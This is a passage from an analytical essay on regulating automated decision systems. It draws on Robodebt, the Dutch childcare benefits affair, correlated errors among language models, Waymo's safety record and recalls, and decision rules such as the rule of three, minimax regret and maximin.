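| **March 2019** | Government solicitors found no statutory basis for it in a case before the Federal Court | Officials recalculated that claimant's debt as zero and sought further advice |
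| **September 2019** | The Solicitor-General said averaged tax data could not prove a debt without other evidence | The government announced in November that it would stop |

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the tribunal that heard social security appeals set aside some debts because averaging could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income, treating a shared fault as a series of separate mistakes. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily find out about them.

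The commission concluded that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The scheme ran for about 52 months, roughly 34 of them after that point. Earlier detection would have helped less than an official with the authority and willingness to stop the scheme.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts, and it paid A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, which adds A$475 million for compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid more than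 they owed can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 or an individual assessment of their losses. The second settlement also covers people with a psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

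Two of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would help detect such errors sooner. One was that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and the other was that the tribunal's successor publish important social security decisions. iTnews reports that the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. The Australian federal government is now working on a framework to regulate automated decisions.

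### People share mistakes too

Coglianese and Lai point out that an agency can correct one algorithm more easily than it can retrain a large staff, and this is a serious argument for automation. Suppose a misread rule causes 100 wrongful refusals a month, and the agency notices after six months. If correcting the software takes one more month, the total is 700. If caseworkers made the same mistake and retraining them took a year, with errors falling steadily over that time, the total would be about 1,200. The agency could also find everyone affected more easily with software, by searching its records for every case in which the program used the wrong rule.

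This advantage depends on the agency wanting to correct the mistake. Robodebt's central fault would have been simple to fix at any time, but fixing it would have eliminated most of the savings.

Human errors are also linked, contrary to what the example of the 100 caseworkers assumed, because staff share manuals, training, targets and managers. Coglianese and Lai cite research showing that a group tends to exaggerate a bias that affects most of its members. If all 100 caseworkers follow the same wrong instruction, their errors are linked across all 10,000 claims, and the standard deviation could be as large as the software's.

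People designed and defended the unlawful part of Robodebt. In 2015 the department ran a manual version that also relied on the tax data to raise debts when recipients did not respond. A whistle-blower who worked on income reviews said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided, which limited the errors they could correct. Automation made the scheme much larger, but caseworkers with the same instructions would also have raised unlawful debts.

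Both officials and software failed in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare, wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), describes an all-or-nothing rule under which a parent who had failed to pay or document a small part of her own contribution could have to return the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

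Software helped determine which parents officials scrutinised. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that scored applications for risk and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see from the system why a score was high. Officials also acted against whole groups on their own initiative. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping payments to more than 200 families because they used the same childcare agency.

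A better model would have sent fewer foreign parents to investigators, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have applied to those it selected. Discrimination in selection would have remained under a fairer rule, although the harm to each parent would have been smaller. For years, none of the three apparently independent safeguards, officials, software and courts, corrected the rule. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

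The variance formula depends on how many decisions share a cause, whether people or programs make them. Automation tends to increase that number, since one program can replace many people who might each have read a rule differently. The increase is smaller at an agency that already gives its staff detailed instructions and forbids exceptions, because their decisions vary less to begin with.

### When many agencies buy the same model

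A fault in one state's software normally stays in that state. Suppose 50 agencies each decide 10,000 claims a year and together make 29,500 errors in an average year. If errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each agency and none between agencies, some agencies' good years partly offset others' bad years, and the standard deviation of the total is about 5,300. If all 50 use the same model and the correlation of 0.1 applies across all 500,000 claims, the standard deviation is about 37,000, more than the average number of errors.

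Buying models from different companies reduces repeated errors only if the models make different mistakes, and several recent studies suggest that large language models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this.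 Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

These comparisons have no human baseline. People who got a question wrong would presumably also cluster on the more tempting wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does compare models with people. Three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions. The choice of questions matters a great deal, because a surprising outcome will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The gap between 0.77 and 0.3 is large enough that models probably share more errors than people do, though I would not rely on its exact size.

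The evidence closest to an agency's work is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The study also tested majority voting among 15 models. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. The study's majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but an agency would not know which model was right. Some of the shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones, although weak models would also do much better together if their errors were independent.

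An agency might use a second company's model to check the first, but this is also less reliable when the two models share errors. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A benefits agency that relied on such a check would record a low error rate and take longer to discover the fault. The agency should also have people compare a random sample of decisions with the law.

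The main danger for claimants is that every institution they apply to could refuse them because all of them use the same model. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all 20 used one model, they would all pick the same people, and 75% of applicants would get no interview.

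The case for worrying less about shared algorithms in hiring does not carry over to public benefits. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg, who argue that shared algorithms can benefit job applicants on average, because employers still hire about the same number of people and applicants with several offers can choose between them. But someone wrongly refused food assistance, housing support and unemployment payments gains nothing from another claimant's success, and the three agencies are not competing to pay her.

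If one of the 50 agencies using the model finds that it misreads irregular wages and tells the other 49, they can check their own cases the same week. The supplier could then correct the model for all of them at once, though an update that introduced a new fault would reach them just as quickly.

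## Deciding when error rates are not known

The worked examples so far assumed that the agency already knew the error rates of its software and its caseworkers. But when a supplier sends out an update, nobody knows the new version's error rate until somebody has checked a sample of its decisions. Economists call this uncertainty, and use "risk" for decisions where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, a distinction Frank Knight drew in 1921. A regulator deciding whether to approve a new kind of driverless car faces uncertainty, because it doesn't know how often the car will make errors, whereas a casino knows how often each number comes up at roulette.

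The simplest cause of uncertainty is a lack of trials, because a small pilot can easily miss a rare fault.

Conditions can also change after testing. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carried passengers on city streets for years before it began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Waymo's record on city streets was therefore weak evidence about how its cars would handle a freeway lane closed for roadworks.

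An update can add a fault to a system that used to work. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes one example. Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

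People also change their behaviour once they know how a system works. Claimants may learn which wording gets an application approved, and pedestrians may step in front of driverless cars that they expect to stop. An error rate measured in the first month of use may therefore be wrong by the second year.

Human error rates are often unknown too. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of property-damage crashes are missing from police records. A benefits agency has no count of the wrongful refusals that nobody appealed.

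### The rule of three

Suppose software gets every one of n test cases right. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If it has a chance p of failing in each case, and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

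95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an agency that tests 300 claims and finds no wrongful refusals can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful refusals is below 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it would need to test 3,000 claims and find none.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human death rate they used, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives

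n = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. On average, they would be involved in three deaths over that distance. Even cars with half the human death rate would fail 78% of the time. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

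Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the calculation assumes the car and its use stay the same. Applied strictly, this assumption would require Waymo to start counting again after every software release. In practice, much of a system's behaviour carries over from one version to the next, so some of the old evidence still counts, but how much is a matter of judgement.

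### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, close to RAND's 275 million. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury or death** | 95% | 55 |
| **Any injury** | 82% | 841 |
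| **Airbag deployment in any vehicle** | 82% | 357 |

These figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo's earlier data, which ran to December 2025, also implies three such crashes, so the cars seem to have had none in the next 100 million miles. By the rule of three, that would put their rate below 3 per 100 million miles, compared with 21 for human drivers.

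But some recent crashes may be missing, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it gets the police report. Three more serious crashes would reduce the 95% figure to about 90%. The injury comparison also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human rate. Without that correction, the reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution. But it used crash reports that NHTSA requires and methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data so others can check the results. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

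Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. The comparison also excludes freeways, where the cars have driven relatively few miles.

### Recalls and investigations

Regulators have often acted on particular incidents rather than crash rates. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The details below come from its school-bus filing, Fox Business's *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

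| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2025** | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Updated the software |
| **May 2026** | Slowed for flooded roads but did not stop | 3,791 | Restricted driving in bad weather |
| **June 2026** | Entered closed freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Stopped freeway driving while it worked on a fix |
| **November 2026** | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped freeway driving again |
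| **November 2026** | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Updated the software |

Waymo discovered the school-bus fault quickly. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, and every affected car had new software by 17 November. But RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate.

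The freeway fault also recurred. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and the next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there.

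Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure covers only surface streets, so it is weak evidence against the ban. Similar incidents had happened in May, and a car that enters a closed lane at speed could kill several workers. The DMV let Waymo continue on surface streets, where the evidence of safety is much stronger.

Incidents without injuries are much more common than deaths, so regulators can use them to detect a dangerous pattern without waiting for someone to die. These incidents are harder to compare with human driving, because people also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses, and police catch only some of the drivers who do. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses.

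### Average drivers and careful drivers

Waymo's benchmark is all human drivers in its cities, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is the right benchmark for estimating how replacing today's drivers would affect the number of crashes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

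If careful drivers covered 80% of all miles but had only half the crashes, their crash rate would be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5% of the average. A driverless car that crashed 25% less often than the average driver would then crash 20% more often than a careful one. Waymo's injury-crash rate, at 18% of the average, would easily meet a careful-driver standard based on these invented numbers. Real numbers are hard to find because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. In simulations, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it has no crash rate for such drivers on real roads.

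It is also unclear how far the standard should apply to individual manoeuvres. The Act refers to a level of safety, which suggests overall performance. But British law already uses a very similar phrase to judge individual motorists, who drive carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a "competent and careful driver". Under that test, passing a school bus with its stop arm out would be careless however few crashes the driver has had.

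American regulators face the same problem. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Motor1, Waymo says that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. But NHTSA says in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it will investigate whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

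### The case for early approval

Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes their model, which compared 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. They considered three policies, which would allow the cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver. According to results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in every combination they explored in the long term. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

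Early approval can save lives in two ways. If human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year and driverless cars would kill 900, replacing the drivers five years earlier saves 500 lives. Driverless cars may also improve faster with more experience on the road, so early approval could make them 90% safer sooner.

The argument assumes that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer, but they can't tell from deaths alone. A company whose cars were 10% safer would have to drive about 25 billion miles, roughly 90 times Waymo's total, for even a 50% chance of showing it at the usual level of confidence. Regulators could use injuries, which are much more common, but they would have to assume that deaths fell by a similar percentage.

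Companies can also learn from simulations and from driving with a safety operator, which weakens another assumption, that the cars need public deployment to improve. After California's ban, Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo's school-bus fault also shows that a new release can be worse than the last one in some situations.

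Early approval could also provoke a backlash. Suppose it saves 500 lives but adds a 10% chance that a terrible crash leads to a long ban, which would cause 8,000 deaths. The expected loss from the ban is then 800 lives, so waiting would be better. Nobody knows the real probability, and a regulator could use this argument to justify almost any delay, so it should explain why it expects a backlash.

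Kalra and Groves make a strong case against demanding near-perfection from a car that is clearly safer than human drivers. Their model is much less useful for deciding whether a new company's car is safer at all, a judgement regulators may have to make almost immediately. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, before the agency could have had useful crash statistics.

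### Expected value and minimax regret

A benefits agency might face a similar choice. Suppose its caseworkers cause 5,000 units of harm a year. New software would cause 2,000 if it works well and 10,000 if it has a serious fault, and the agency can't tell which. The agency could also let the software decide a random quarter of claims.

| | Harm if the software works | Harm if it has a fault | Largest regret |
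|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep caseworkers** | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| **Automate a quarter of claims** | 4,250 | 6,250 | 2,250 |
| **Automate every claim** | 2,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

To compare expected harm, the agency needs q, the probability of a fault. Automating every claim causes an expected 2,000(1 − q) + 10,000q units of harm, which is less than the 5,000 from automating none if q is below 37.5%. The agency should therefore automate every claim if it thinks q is below that threshold, and none if it thinks q is above it. Automating a quarter of claims is never the best choice on this measure, because its expected harm always lies between the other two.

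Minimax regret can be used without a probability. Regret is the harm from an option minus the harm from the best option in the same circumstances. If the software works, keeping caseworkers causes 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 units of avoidable harm. If it has a fault, automating everything causes 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is automating a quarter of claims. Maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, would mean keeping the caseworkers.

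Minimax regret is attractive when officials have no good basis for estimating q, since it counts both the harm from a bad system and the harm from rejecting a good one. But it gives the same answer whether the chance of a fault is 50% or one in a thousand, so an agency that has useful evidence about the probability should use it. The rule can also reverse its ranking of two options when somebody adds a third, because the new option may change the best available result.

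### Buying information

If the agency wants to minimize expected harm, the only reason to automate a quarter of claims is what it would learn. Suppose the chance of a fault is 30%. If the agency automates everything immediately and doesn't notice a fault for a year, the expected harm is 4,400 units. Suppose instead that a three-month trial, with caseworkers still deciding every claim, would show for certain whether the fault exists. The caseworkers cause 1,250 units of harm during the trial. The agency then uses whichever process is better for the rest of the year, with an expected harm of 0.75 × (0.7 × 2,000 + 0.3 × 5,000) = 2,175. The total is 3,425, so the trial reduces expected harm by 975 units. With these numbers, a trial is worth the delay if the chance of a fault is above about 13%.

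In a silent trial, the software processes real claims alongside staff, but staff don't see or act on its answers. Independent reviewers can then compare the software's decisions with the staff's, including some cases where the two agree. A silent trial is safe for claimants, but it can't show how staff or claimants would respond to the software. When only the software would have approved a claim, the trial also can't show what would have happened after approval, which is the selective labels problem again.

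The agency can compare the error rates of caseworkers and software by assigning claims to them at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 8% to 5%, it needs about 1,050 eligible claims in each group. Some people will object to a lottery that decides who gets the software. The objection is weaker when the agency doesn't know which process is better, and the agency can let anyone whose claim is refused have a caseworker review the decision.

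The agency can then increase the software's share of claims in stages. The rule of three shows how fast. If the software has decided n claims without a serious failure, and the next stage contains m claims, then

upper bound on expected failures in the next stage ≈ 3m/n

After 300 claims without a failure, the next 300 could contain up to three failures on average, and the next 30,000 up to 300. An agency that could correct only a few serious failures at a time should roughly double the total number of claims at each stage. If nobody could correct a failure, even three may be too many.

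Officials should decide before a rollout what result would stop it. Otherwise they may explain away bad results, especially if their budget depends on the savings, as it did with Robodebt. They may also overreact to chance. If an agency tests each month's figures separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a system no worse than its staff has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. The agency should at the same time choose how often to check, set a limit that allows for repeated checks, and name someone with the power to stop the rollout.

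An agency also needs to test each update before release. It can start by running the new version on a fixed set of old cases, including every kind that previously caused trouble, and reviewing each decision that changed. Waymo says it checks each release against acceptance criteria, yet the school-bus fault still reached public roads. The agency should therefore use each update on a small share of cases first and keep the old version ready.

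### Who should carry the burden of proof

Suppose driverless cars are involved in three deaths in 275 million miles, the same number expected of human drivers. After allowing for chance, their true death rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to nearly three times it. That range is too wide to prove either that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers or that they are more dangerous. Whether they stay on the road therefore depends on whether the manufacturer has to prove the former or the regulator has to prove the latter.

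Governments divide this burden differently. Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts after a problem appears. Britain's Act requires authorisation first. California also requires a permit, and CBS News reports that the freeway ban there will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

Regulators have good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. A manufacturer of self-driving cars has the driving logs and can run more tests, while a pedestrian has neither the logs nor the means to test the cars. Similarly, a benefits agency can test its software on thousands of files, but a claimant usually sees only her own refusal. Requiring a company or agency to produce evidence before it expands its use of a system also gives it a reason to collect that evidence.

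The main objection to a heavy burden of proof is that delay also causes deaths, as Kalra and Groves argue, and that the burden protects the existing process however bad it is. A regulator can reduce this problem by asking for less evidence at first. A small, supervised and reversible trial might need only a plausible case that the system is safe, while approval for every road or every claim should need much more. An agency that keeps its caseworkers should also have to measure their errors, because otherwise nobody could show that software was better.

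Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that driverless cars should meet "a higher standard". That could mean stronger evidence or greater safety. Requiring stronger evidence is reasonable for a new system, because people have driven for over a century and a driverless car may behave differently after its next update. But if good evidence shows that a car is somewhat safer than the people it would replace, a regulator that still requires it to be far safer is accepting deaths it could have prevented.

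## Guarding against catastrophic failure

Trials and staged rollouts help a regulator find and correct faults early. They offer less protection against catastrophic failures, which cause harm so large or irreversible that later correction cannot repair it. Death is the clearest example of such harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

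Scale can also make a failure catastrophic, even if each error alone would be easy to reverse. An agency can restore one household's food benefit in a day, but if software stopped payments to a million households overnight, many would go hungry or miss their rent before staff reached their files.

An agency can also lose the ability to recover from a failure. Suppose the program overwrote each household's income record when it stopped the payments, and nobody had kept a backup. Staff would no longer know whom to repay or how much. The agency would also struggle to recover if it had dismissed everyone who could decide a claim without the software.

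### A lower average and a worse tail

An automated system can do less harm than caseworkers on average and still do far more in its worst years. Suppose an agency's caseworkers cause 5,000 units of harm every year. The agency's new system would usually cause 3,000, but each year it would have a 1 in 200 chance of a failure that causes 200,000.

| | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm in an ordinary year** | 5,000 | 3,000 |
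| **Average harm per year** | 5,000 | 3,985 |
| **Average harm in the worst 1% of years** | 5,000 | 101,500 |

The system's average is 0.995 × 3,000 + 0.005 × 200,000 = 3,985, about a fifth lower than the caseworkers'. But half of the years in its worst 1% are catastrophic, so its average over that 1% is about 20 times the caseworkers'.

The danger would probably not show in the system's record. The system has a 95% chance of running for ten years without a catastrophe, and an auditor would then see ten years with 40% less harm. An agency that trusted the 1 in 200 figure might reasonably choose the system, because its average harm is lower even with the catastrophe included. But that figure is the hardest to estimate, and if the true chance were above about 1 in 98, the system would be worse on average too.

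### Sunstein's case for maximin

When nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, a regulator might use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends a limited version that draws on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulators know what could happen but cannot say how likely it is.
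2. The worst case under one option is grave, and much worse than the worst case under the other.
3. Avoiding that worst case has a tolerable price.
4. When the odds are unknown, it is reasonable to pay a tolerable price to rule out a grave outcome.
5. Regulators should therefore choose the option with the less bad worst case.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two options. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems sensible to give up a possible extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

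Some economists reject the claim that probabilities can be unknown. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, but that this doesn't make those probabilities a sound basis for policy.

He accepts that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can more often give a range, which may let them decide without maximin. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having anywhere in that range. In the example above, if the chance of a catastrophe were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 150, the system would be better on average throughout the range.

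The worst case also has to be much worse than the worst case under the alternative. Suppose that allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, because a ban loses nothing. Sunstein thinks a regulator might reject that result if a $10 million loss is not very serious. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which prevents bans based on far-fetched threats. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must already know something about its probability.

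The hardest condition for maximin to satisfy is that following it must not require giving up too much. Rawls limited the rule to people who care very little about what they give up. Critics say this makes the argument trivial, since everyone would pay a dollar to avoid a catastrophe. Sunstein relaxes the condition to allow a substantial sacrifice, but not an extremely large one. He also points out that a society facing 20 possible catastrophes might spend everything it had on the first and have nothing left for a lesser disaster with a 90% chance of happening. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, because it would probably reduce well-being.

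A ban on the benefits system would give up 2,000 units in every ordinary year. A daily backup of the income records might use up the equivalent of ten units a year and remove one of the worst outcomes. Maximin is therefore usually a stronger argument for adding a safeguard than for rejecting automation.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked Rawls's use of the maximin rule with an example about two jobs. You live in New York and can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly there, and the plane might crash. Since death is worse than a dull job, maximin requires you to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash and however much you want the better job.

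Expected value gives a more sensible answer. Suppose the New York job is worth 20 to you, the Chicago job 100 and death −1,000,000. If p is the chance of a crash, Chicago is better when

100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p > 20

which is true if p is below about 1 in 12,500. Commercial flights are far safer than that. Harsanyi's basic complaint is that maximin lets an extremely unlikely event decide everything, and that making it a thousand times less likely would change nothing. He argues that maximin is reasonable only when it leads to roughly the same expected value as the best available choice.

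This is a convincing objection to using maximin for every decision. It is weaker against Sunstein's version, because airlines' safety records show roughly how often planes crash, and Sunstein would apply the rule only where no such record exists. But Harsanyi's objection applies again once a regulator can put even a rough upper limit on the probability. If engineers can show that a failure has less than a one in a million chance of happening, the regulator should use that information.

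### Challenger and the human tail

Keeping people in charge doesn't necessarily remove the risk of catastrophe. On 28 January 1986 a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because cold weather could stop the seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

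Coglianese and Lai blame the Challenger disaster on group pressure among the managers and fatigue among the main decision-makers, but they don't claim that AI would have prevented it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

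If the worst outcome under both human and automated control is the loss of the crew, maximin ranks them equally, and the regulator has to consider probabilities again. The benefits example favored the caseworkers by assuming they had no catastrophic years. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials and judges enforced a ruinous reading of the law for years.

### Limits that regulators already use

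Safety regulators rarely use maximin. They accept some chance of a catastrophe but limit how high that chance can be. For large aeroplanes, the FAA requires failures with worse effects to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| **Major** | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
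| **Hazardous** | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| **Catastrophic** | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. Checking the combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

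A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with this number alone. The FAA also requires, with very narrow exceptions, that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that it is rare enough is not sufficient.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial risks, divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must reduce it further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the bands come from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

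HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the upper limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, ten times stricter than the limit for workers. For accidents at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people, the limit is 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE based that figure on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, so a regulator of automated decisions can't simply copy it.

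HSE also says these limits "rarely bite". Most industries do much better, and public concern often matters more than the calculated risk to an individual. In practice, HSE starts by requiring recognised good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when a worker uses the machine for only a minute.

HSE takes costs into account in its middle band of risk but not in its top band, except in special cases such as rescue work. Many people seem to like this combination of trade-offs and a limit. Sunstein cites experiments on dividing up goods in which most participants wanted the highest average welfare, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum.

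### When testing cannot provide the evidence

By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without that failure. A thousand aeroplanes flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete those hours. Showing that HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year is met would similarly take 15,000 years of accident-free operation, combined across identical sites.

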